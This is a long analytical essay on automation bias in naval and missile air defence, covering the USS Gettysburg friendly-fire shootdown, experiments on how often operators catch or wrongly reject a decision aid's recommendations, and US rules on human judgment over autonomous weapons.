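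Even an expert may struggle after a long, quiet watch. Major General Michael Vane described a Patriot operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". Hawley wrote that people are very poor at monitoring a machine for long periods and stepping in when it fails. More training can help operators recognise a wrong classification, but it helps less when their attention has drifted.

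### Did the Navy trust people more?

Kahn and colleagues contrast how the Army and the Navy used weapons that could fire automatically. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy had several qualified sailors work to identify each track and used automatic fire more sparingly. Kahn and colleagues describe Patriot as having "a bias towards the system" and the Navy's Aegis as having "a bias towards the human".

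The two services differed in their default setting and probably in training. The difference may have come less from their attitudes to machines than from the threats they expected. The Army's guidance justified automatic mode by the short time available against ballistic missiles. A ship's crew also faces airliners, helicopters and boats, which often leave more time and are easier to confuse with something harmless. Separating attitude from circumstances would require comparing how the two services set their systems against the same threat.

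The evidence from accidents is also weaker than it looks. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of people distrusting a machine, and write that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian, which it had not. The false F-14 report began with automation bias in a crew from the Navy, the service that supposedly favoured human judgment.

A month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, another Aegis cruiser fired at friendly aircraft. Navy investigators again found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology (Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025)).

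### Gettysburg: two missiles in about a minute

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg commanded air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 December the group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen for the first time. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

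The times below are in Greenwich Mean Time and come from an Air Force Times account of the Navy's 152-page investigation. It was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the Gettysburg fired.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The strike group launches its attack |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | The Link 16 data link is down |
| 23:25 | The Gettysburg fires its first missile, and the group's lawyer notices signs that the target is friendly |
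| 23:26 | By now the ship has fired a second missile, at another jet |
| About 23:30 | The officer watching the battle for the admiral has still not ordered a ceasefire |

The first target was an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets and was approaching the carrier to land. Its pilot thought the missile was chasing a drone until it turned towards the jet. Both crew members ejected before the missile struck, and rescuers recovered them.

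The crew of the second jet had refueled from the first shortly before and had just watched it explode. They used their afterburners to try to outrun the missile and were ready to eject. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a target but did not fire at it.

The Gettysburg's crew believed both jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. Their displays had labelled the jets only as "unknown", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The watch team thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, so anything still flying towards the group seemed likely to be hostile.

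### How the jets became "unknown"

Several sources of information should have identified the jets as friendly. One was Link 16, a data link over which each aircraft reports its own identity and position. The link had deteriorated in the preceding weeks and kept failing in the final hours. It was working again two hours before the shots, but investigators still listed a fault with the position messages among the ship's problems.

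IFF was also unreliable. The newest military mode, Mode 5, is encrypted, so a valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Investigators found that the Gettysburg's equipment sometimes displayed old replies, failed to show Mode 5 replies, or did not match them with data shared by other ships (The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports second-hand that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day, which would be two or three times in a six-hour watch.

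The ship's own radar coverage was reduced while a helicopter landed, and full coverage returned only shortly before the shots. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty too. The combat information centre was changing watch as the jets came back, and the sailors taking over did not know about the IFF fault (The Washington Times (2025)).

That missing information could have changed the decision. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 20 of the tracks approaching the group is a missile and the rest are friendly jets. If working equipment shows replies from 98 per cent of the jets, a track with no reply has about a 72 per cent chance of being a missile. If a fault hides half of the replies, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. The new watch would have seen the same empty space on the display in either case, so they could judge what a missing reply meant only if someone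 told them how well the IFF equipment was working.

This was the kind of automation bias in which people miss a problem because the system doesn't warn them. Investigators cited an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly. They also found that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly. Speed may have been one of them, since a jet preparing to land on a carrier normally flies much more slowly than a cruise missile.

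### Identifications that did not reach the captain

In early 2025, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described some of the missed evidence in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, published by Station HYPO. Eyer relied on unnamed informants and wrote before the Navy released its findings. Those findings support Eyer's account of IFF and Link 16, but the details about individual operators still depend on the informants.

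According to Eyer, at least one operator on the Gettysburg received a positive Mode 5 reply from the first jet. The ship then cut its radar coverage for the helicopter, and when it detected the jet again, somebody identified the jet as an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but was not forceful or persistent enough for others to take notice.

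On the Vincennes, one person loudly repeated a wrong report until the captain acted on it. On the Gettysburg, if Eyer is right, several people had the correct answer but none got it to the captain, Justin Hodges. The Navy expects "forceful backup" from sailors, meaning that they keep speaking up about a mistake until someone responds. But an operator who has pressed the right button may reasonably think the job is done, so the software should at least have warned that the message had not gone through.

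Eyer also describes a safeguard in the missile system that automatically sends a Mode 5 query before a launch and blocks the shot if the target gives a valid reply, even if the captain has ordered it. The safeguard depends on the reply reaching the ship's main tactical software, but Eyer writes that this software sometimes delayed Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and reports about radar signals. Nobody had told the crew about these faults.

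Safeguards that share a fault protect much less than the same number of independent ones. If three sources of identification each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. If a software fault also blocks all three in one case out of 50, they fail together about once in 48. Adding a fourth source helps little if its messages pass through the same software. A pilot's voice on a separate radio would help more, if someone was monitoring that radio.

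### Stopping the shots

The strike group used command by negation, so the admiral's staff could have cancelled either shot. Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at the second jet (Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*).

The staff had very little time, because the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. The group's lawyer noticed the friendly tracks only at about the time of the first shot. Somebody then said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who was following events on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Those aboard the Gettysburg either did not hear calls to cease fire or ignored them.

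A helicopter commander who saw one of the missiles told investigators that there had been no warning before the shot (Business Insider). That account may reflect only what the helicopter crew could hear. But if the Gettysburg did not announce its targets clearly, the people who knew the aircraft were friendly had no chance to object before launch, when a veto works best.

The strike group had also had little practice working together. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. The Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and rejoined it in the Red Sea three days beforehand. Its crew did not help plan the attack on Yemen, and many of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.

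A crew that knew the return plan could have made up for some of the faulty equipment. If the schedule had shown two jets still in the air, the crew would have realized that not everyone had landed. But the plan changed during the night, when commanders reassigned strike aircraft to defend the ships. The change surprised Hodges, who raised concerns with superiors.

### Who was responsible?

The investigators called Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given the "totality of information" available. They also accepted that earlier decisions, some outside Hodges's control, had limited Hodges's choices, and that the crew could not restore Hodges's understanding of the situation.

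This is a stricter standard than senior officers applied in 1988 to Rogers, the captain of the Vincennes. They judged him mainly on what his crew had told him, and would have judged him much more harshly on everything in the ship's computers. The stricter standard gives captains a reason to find out whether their equipment works and their crews speak up, but it also holds them responsible for reports they never received.

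The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only failures of training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention the equipment. Yet officials told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives. The spending on Aegis is good evidence that the Navy took the technical causes seriously.

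Vice Admiral George Wikoff accepted some responsibility as fleet commander and wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and a strike group that had little practice working together. A single IFF failure might have been tolerable in a group that had trained together for weeks.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Several news reports say Hodges was "relieved", but navies also use this word for an ordinary handover, and officials said the change of command was on schedule (*Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025)). The Navy has not published what happened to individual crew members. A senior official said the possible measures ranged from making someone requalify for a watch position to proceedings under military law (Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*).

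### Hessen and later combat

In February 2024, ten months before the Gettysburg incident, the German frigate Hessen misidentified an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea and fired missiles at it. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned. If an officer approved the launch, as is normal practice for such missiles, that officer did not catch the mistake.

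The stakes were lower because nobody was aboard the drone. A captain can reasonably accept a higher risk of destroying a friendly drone than of killing two aviators, but only if the crew can tell that the contact is a drone. The Gettysburg's crew thought they were firing at missiles, which also have nobody aboard.

Ships have since spent much longer in combat. Hlad (2026), in *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*, reports that USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. fended off scores of Iranian missiles and drones during a ten-month deployment. Such deployments could provide a much better basis for estimating error rates than the 11 Patriot launches of 2003, if the Navy published how often crews labelled friendly aircraft as unknown or hostile and how often they corrected the label before firing. Shootdown counts alone would omit the errors that crews caught.

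### Wrong labels and missing identities

In the Patriot shootdowns, the computer wrongly identified friendly aircraft as missiles. On the Gettysburg, the display showed the tracks as "unknown", and people concluded that they were missiles. The Patriot crews needed a reason to doubt the computer, while the Gettysburg's crew needed to know how much information they were missing.

If the Gettysburg had been set to fire automatically, it might not have shot at the jets, depending on the rule. Under a doctrine statement that allowed fire only at tracks already labelled hostile, the ship would not have fired at an unknown one. But with an identification rule like the one in the earlier example, which labels fast aircraft hostile if they give no IFF reply, it might have fired just as it did. Captains cannot assume that a person will be more cautious than the software, since people here treated an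 uncertain track as a target.

An extra approver looking at the same display would have added little in any of these cases. For the Tornado, useful checks would have been calling a headquarters that knew where friendly aircraft were, or watching the flight path for a few more seconds. On the Gettysburg, an officer could have asked the carrier whether all its jets were back. The software could also have warned the crew that IFF was faulty whenever they selected an unknown track, so that the information would not be lost at a change of watch.

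A crew facing a real missile may not have time for these checks. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and Navy investigators found that people across the Truman's strike group had enough time and information to prevent the 2024 shootdown.

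## Experiments on when operators accept or overrule a machine

In an experiment, the researcher decides which recommendations are wrong, and so can count the bad ones that operators catch and the good ones that operators reject. Accident inquiries seldom count these cases.

### Two override rates

A human check helps when the person overrules a wrong recommendation and does harm when the person overrules or delays a correct one. Measuring its effect requires both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations the person overrules, and the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct recommendations the person overrules.

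Suppose a decision aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. The operator rejects half of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the right ones. Ten wrong recommendations still get through and 49 right ones are rejected, so the ship makes 59 errors, compared with 20 if it had followed every recommendation.

The check can still be worth having if a wrong action does much more harm than a lost right one. If e is the share of wrong recommendations, c the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate, the check pays when

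cost of a wrong action ÷ cost of a lost right action > (1 − e)f ÷ ec

In the example the threshold is 4.9. If each rejected shot at a real missile leads to 18.5 deaths on average, the figure used earlier to compare automatic modes, the 49 rejections lead to about 907 deaths. The 10 catches save 20 lives if each spares a friendly jet with a crew of two, and the ship would then be better off without the check. They save 2,900 if each spares an airliner with 290 people aboard, which makes the check well worth having. A close-in gun that stopped four out of five of the missiles the crew had let through would cut the deaths to about 181, still far more than the 20 lives saved in the case of the jets.

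The verdict also depends on how often the aid is wrong. If 20 per cent of its recommendations were wrong, the same operator would catch 100 errors and reject 40 correct recommendations. Delay has the opposite effect. If checking made 2 per cent of the 931 correct recommendations that the operator accepted arrive too late, another 19 would be lost and the threshold would rise from 4.9 to about 6.8.

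Navies already accept this reasoning for some tasks. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a carrier catapult launch because the computer sets the safest angle and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*).

### An aid that was right 94 per cent of the time

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran many of the early experiments on automation bias. In one of the studies Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*, 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. They had 10 seconds to respond to a gauge in its red zone.

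Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always correct, so they could have detected every failure by checking the gauges and map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so they caught about 35 per cent of them. When the aid was right, they failed to respond correctly about 6 per cent of the time. Some of those failures were probably slips, so they wrongly rejected correct advice at most 6 per cent of the time.

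The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for the group without it. With the aid, they gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If an error on those 12 had counted more than 1.8 times as much as an ordinary error, the group without the aid would have scored higher.

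On average, these students estimated that 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94 per cent were. An operator's doubts about a machine therefore do not reliably predict whether the operator will check it. Students who thought the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors, and those who noticed more of its failures made fewer. The second finding is hard to interpret, because people who check more will also notice more failures.

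Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of highly automated airliners through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Some pilots also "remembered" cues they had expected but that never appeared. The crew of the Vincennes similarly recalled a descent that the ship's tapes contradicted.

### The Navy's research after the Vincennes

The US Navy responded to the Vincennes shootdown with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran through most of the 1990s. The programme covered displays and team training.

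Researchers built a prototype display for captains and tactical action officers. It plotted a track's past height and position, so officers could see whether it was climbing, and listed the evidence for and against the track being a threat. The training taught teams to summarise the situation at intervals, pass on information before being asked, and review their own mistakes after each exercise. In simulated air-defence battles, officers with the display generally kept better track of the important contacts, and teams with the training generally worked together better.

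Both measures address failures that occurred on the Vincennes, and the participants were naval personnel, which makes TADMUS more relevant to warships than most of this research. But the programme mainly assessed how well people understood the situation and worked as a team, so it provides little basis for estimating how often a crew would overrule a right or wrong recommendation.

### Redirecting missiles and planning strikes

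Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, studied decisions closer to a recommendation to fire. The Navy was then developing a Tomahawk that an operator could redirect in flight, and expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike. When a new target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that had just switched on its radar, the operator would have to choose which missile to send.

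In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain divided the choice of missile into two parts. A computer can quickly rule out missiles with too little fuel or the wrong warhead. Choosing among the rest is harder to automate, because the operator may know that another target is about to appear or that one missile's communications are failing.

The designers tested the second part on 64 engineering undergraduates who had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Some saw a printed table of data about the missiles, and others saw the same table with the computer's suggestions marked. More automation did not necessarily lead to better decisions, and the test showed a potential for automation bias, so the designers kept automation of the final choice to a minimum. Paper sketches and students are a weak basis for designing a weapon's controls, but this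 division of work is sensible because the computer does the tedious elimination and the operator makes the choice that may depend on facts the computer lacks.

In a later experiment on Tomahawk planning, people could choose when to use the aid. Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues asked 16 people, mostly from MIT, to match missiles to missions in five minutes (*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, 2009). The aid could immediately produce a complete plan, which always obeyed the fixed rules, such as the type of warhead each mission needed, but was usually not the best available. In one of the two scenarios, headquarters reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan.

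The odds of calling on the aid were twice as high in the scenario with the late change, but plan quality did not differ measurably between scenarios. Either the aid made up for the lost time, or the pressure was too mild to make the plans worse.

Some participants refused to use the aid because they did not know how it worked and expected to do better by hand. The experimenters had the impression that the change of priorities caused these participants the most difficulty. Others said afterwards that they should have used the aid but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The participant who made the best plan under time pressure accepted the computer's solution as good enough and then improved one pair of assignments. These are anecdotes from a study of 16 people, but they suggest that a crew needs to practise with an aid before an emergency.

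### What a clock does to checking

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used a task that let them control the AI's advice exactly. Online participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time, and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. Timed rounds had a clock and a recommended maximum of 60 seconds per patient.

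In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some with timers and some without. The timers led those who saw the AI's recommendation from the start to accept a larger share of the inferior and wrong recommendations, even though a minute was enough for most puzzles.

The smaller experiment, with 159 people, alternated timed and untimed rounds. After a timed round, people kept working quickly even when the time limit was removed. If sailors behave the same way, a crew that mostly drills for missile attacks with ten seconds to respond may also rush a decision about an aircraft when it has ten minutes. The Army's training of Patriot crews to react quickly may have led them to rush decisions in this way in 2003.

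People who accepted many bad recommendations in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. In rounds that mixed several kinds of assistance, only those who accepted few bad recommendations did better with the AI than either people or the AI did alone. A navy could look for the same difference among its watch officers in a simulator and give more practice to those who rarely overrule recommendations.

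### Nine thousand civilians

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to use the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. Each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst offered an identification, and participants could change their answer or keep it.

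People with little background in AI switched after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

A switching rate does not measure bias by itself, because it counts both switches that correct errors and switches that introduce them. The share of switches that lead to the right answer is more useful, and Horowitz and Kahn report it for people who had done badly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the switches that the researchers scored led to the right answer, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most background. This suggests that knowledge of AI helped people choose when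 to switch.

The advice was about as accurate as guessing, which limits what the results show about under-reliance. Participants chose between friend and enemy, and the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong, with about equal numbers of each. Participants did not know how often the advice was wrong, but those who ignored it gave up no useful information.

The participants were not good at the task either. In practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. They therefore had little basis for overruling advice, whether it was right or wrong.

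### Cadets compared with civilians

In May 2025 researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 8.3 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, against 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These estimates are adjusted for sex, age, practice scores and background in AI, and cover only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer against the guide.

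The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. These very high figures probably do not measure false rejections, because the count seems to include cases in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The researchers say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the paper counts 516 cases, almost the full number expected with AI advice, since 236 cadets judging five easier aircraft each, with advice 44 per cent of the time, would produce about 519. A cadet who was right from the start and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice.

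Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the young civilians. It is sensible to consider how well an adviser has been tested, but in this experiment both advisers were wrong equally often. If a navy or manufacturer overstated how thoroughly it had tested an aid, people who give weight to testing would be more exposed to the aid's errors.

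The comparison does not establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, against 52 per cent for the civilians. More of the cadets studied science or engineering, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences but cannot separate the effect of West Point's teaching from the effect of the kind of student who goes there.

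### Two advisers and a late result

In most of these experiments each decision stands alone, but a naval commander often makes a series of linked decisions and sees the result only at the end. To study this, Parakh and Feigh (2026) built a game with one aircraft carrier on each side, described in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Once a minute for up to seven minutes, players had 30 seconds to decide how many of their five aircraft would attack and how many would defend. One AI advised on defence and another on attack.

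Neither adviser was reliably right. The defence adviser tended to launch several aircraft as soon as an enemy appeared. Players did better if they launched late and a few at a time, because each aircraft could stay active for only two minutes. The timing of attacks mattered much less.

Parakh and Feigh analysed six games from each of 26 video-game players. The players were willing to overrule an adviser, but after a loss they often delayed their next attack and kept the same approach to defence, which was the larger cause of their losses.

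A more charitable explanation is that holding aircraft back from an attack is a reasonable way to protect a carrier when nobody has explained the loss. Either way, the players needed to know which recommendation had hurt them, and they could not learn this from the final score. Navy specialists' reviews of each Red Sea engagement could give real crews this kind of information, if the reviews covered the advice given as well as the weapons fired.

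### Remedies that researchers have tested

| Remedy | Effect | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| A second person (Skitka) | None detected | Another operator's attention |
| An order or on-screen prompt to verify (Skitka) | None detected | Not measured |
| Teaching people about automation bias (Skitka) | Followed 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions instead of 3.84, but missed as many unannounced events | Before the task only |
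| Making people answer for their performance (Mosier and colleagues) | None detected | Not measured |
| Own answer before the AI's (Swaroop and colleagues) | Accepted 42 per cent of bad recommendations instead of 56 | 56 seconds per puzzle instead of 39 |

The first three results come from another of Skitka's experiments, in which 48 students worked alone and 48 pairs worked together on the same flight simulator. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, so they caught 46 per cent, and pairs did no better than individuals. If two people had each caught 46 per cent independently, a pair would have caught about 71 per cent. The second person in each pair also had a page of multiplication problems to solve, and only the first could press the buttons. These conditions may make the experiment a weak test of teamwork, but they resemble those in a busy combat information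 centre, where the second person usually has another job to do.

The failure of the verification orders is striking because ordering people to check is easy and looks responsible. Some students had the word "Verify" beside every instruction. A prompt that appears every time doesn't show which instruction is wrong, so people can easily stop noticing it. A warning that appears only when the aid and the instruments disagree might work better, but this experiment did not test one.

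Teaching people about the bias raised the catch rate for wrong instructions from 36 to 57 per cent. With the 20 wrong recommendations in the earlier example, that would mean about four more catches. Skitka counted only the two kinds of automation error, so it is unclear whether the training also made people reject more good instructions. If it raised the false-rejection rate by one percentage point, the crew would lose about 10 more good recommendations. The training could still be worthwhile, but a navy would need to measure false rejections as well as catches to find out.

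The pilots in Mosier's study did not improve when the researchers made them accountable. Pilots who already felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked more and made fewer errors. That sense of accountability may be a trait or habit of good pilots that an order cannot produce, in which case the threat of an inquiry will do little to make a watch officer check.

Asking people for their own answer first is the most promising way to reduce over-reliance during the decision. The figures in the table come from timed rounds in the smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues. The gap in over-reliance was not statistically clear there, but the larger experiment found a significant gap in timed work. Overall accuracy did not measurably improve. People who gave their own answer first accepted fewer bad recommendations, but they were slower and apparently gained less from the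 good ones. Swaroop and colleagues note that experts may pay less attention to advice after working out an answer themselves, which would raise the false-rejection rate.

This method takes 17 extra seconds, so a crew with 10 seconds to stop a supersonic missile cannot use it. A crew with 58 seconds could use it for one missile but not for eight. When an aircraft is 11 minutes away, the delay matters little, and the combat system could hide its suggested identity for the track until the operator has entered their own.

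Less evidence supports a delay without that extra step. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and others in which people given more time relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's suggestion. More time probably helps only if people have something else to look at, such as a flight schedule or a second sensor.

The evidence that explanations help is weak, although they are popular with designers. In the alien-medicine task, every recommendation came with a reason, yet people accepted about half of the bad ones. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people check the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A list of evidence that an operator can compare with the radar, as in the TADMUS display, seems more useful than a sentence justifying the computer's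 choice.

These experiments provide little evidence yet about the effect of confidence scores. Half of the players in the naval game saw a score beside each recommendation, but Parakh and Feigh analysed the two groups together. The score also measured how strongly the software preferred its chosen action, not the chance that the action was best. The first results of the Navy's laser-aid experiment did not cover confidence displays.

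None of these experiments gave people extended practice with an aid that failed in realistic ways, although Patriot crews in 2003 lacked roughly that kind of practice. Telling students about automation bias is a much weaker treatment than letting a watch team shoot down a simulated airliner because it trusted the aid's label. Such practice might well reduce the bias more, but it could also teach the team to distrust an aid that is nearly always right.

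### How far students can stand in for crews

In the recent research, the participants most similar to warship officers are merchant mariners. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 people connected with a Belgian maritime academy, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Respondents looked at pictures of two possible collisions, decided what to do, and then saw the advice of a "maritime assistant".

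Most said that the advice had not changed their decision. The advice was always right and their own answers generally agreed with it, so this is not evidence of stubbornness. Their trust in the assistant was moderate and did not differ measurably with age or experience. In written comments, some worried about faulty sensors and false GPS signals, and others feared that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves. The survey is useful for learning what mariners expect of such a system, but it cannot be used to estimate either override rate.

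Trained crews should have an advantage over students because they know the task. An operator who can identify an aircraft unaided has a reason to object when the computer is wrong. But experience also gives people reasons to trust a machine. One participant in the strike-planning experiment, a veteran Air Force officer, had learned from working with computer-made flight plans to accept them as good enough. In their 2024 report on Aegis and Patriot, Kahn and colleagues also examined Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concluded that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

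These experiments differ from command at sea in their setting as much as in their participants. Students risk a bonus payment or a little course credit and mostly work alone, whereas a captain risks the ship and usually hears the computer's output from someone else. Fear might make a crew check the output more carefully or accept the first answer they get, and an experiment on students cannot show which.

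Wrong advice was also far more common in some of these experiments than it would be from a good combat system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A sailor who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row may therefore be much less likely to catch an error than a student who sees one every few minutes.

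The general pattern probably carries over to warships. People using an aid miss events that it fails to announce and accept more of its mistakes under time pressure, and ordering them to verify its output is not enough to prevent these errors. Students and pilots both made errors of omission and commission, and crews have made similar errors in combat. The percentages do not carry over, so no navy should use 35 or 57 per cent in a safety calculation for a real ship.

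A navy would have to measure its own crews in simulators. If crews catch about 50 per cent of wrong recommendations, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points requires roughly 100 wrong recommendations. If only 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, crews would have to work through about 5,000. Trainers could shorten the test by making the aid fail more often, but crews would then probably trust it less than they would at sea.

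## Should a person have to approve each engagement?

Governments have had to write rules for automatic weapons without good figures on how often trained crews catch a machine's mistakes. The American rule lets a ship fire without anyone approving the shot, and British, NATO and Chinese policies could allow this too. American officials still often describe their rule as keeping a human in the loop.

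### What the American directive requires

The rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define an appropriate level, but it does define three kinds of weapon:

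- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon that operators can stop before it does unacceptable damage.

As Kahn and colleagues describe Auto SM, an Aegis ship on that setting is semi-autonomous, while on Auto-Special it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The directive counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific group, but not a general class such as one model of aircraft. By that test, an officer who approves eight incoming tracks as a single raid has selected the targets, but a captain who switches on a rule against anything low, fast and silent has not, because the captain had no particular target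 in mind.

The directive permits both arrangements. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships against time-critical or saturation attacks do not need this approval, but they still need testing, legal review and trained operators. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. This limit probably gives friendly pilots little protection, because a jet is equipment even with a pilot inside.

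A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vessels, again only under an operator's supervision. A vessel meant to keep choosing targets after losing contact with its operator would therefore seem to need the senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act. The directive does not cover mines, so it would not apply to a weapon like CAPTOR.

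The directive also allows some risk of hitting the wrong target. Under its definition of failure, minimising mistakes means reducing them to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission, not avoiding them by never firing.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official gave a different impression, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The claim is defensible if "in the loop" means that a person activates and supervises the weapon. But Auto-Special would then qualify, and the phrase would no longer indicate who decides to fire. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that people routinely confuse the directive's categories.

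### Changes under way in 2026

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. The update was due by 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Both supervised automatic fire and approval of each shot meet that definition.

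In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, still without a clear definition (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft is more specific about equipment, requiring a way for operators to intervene, a fallback to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures and near misses, which could be the most valuable part of the draft because it would include mistakes that crews caught in time.

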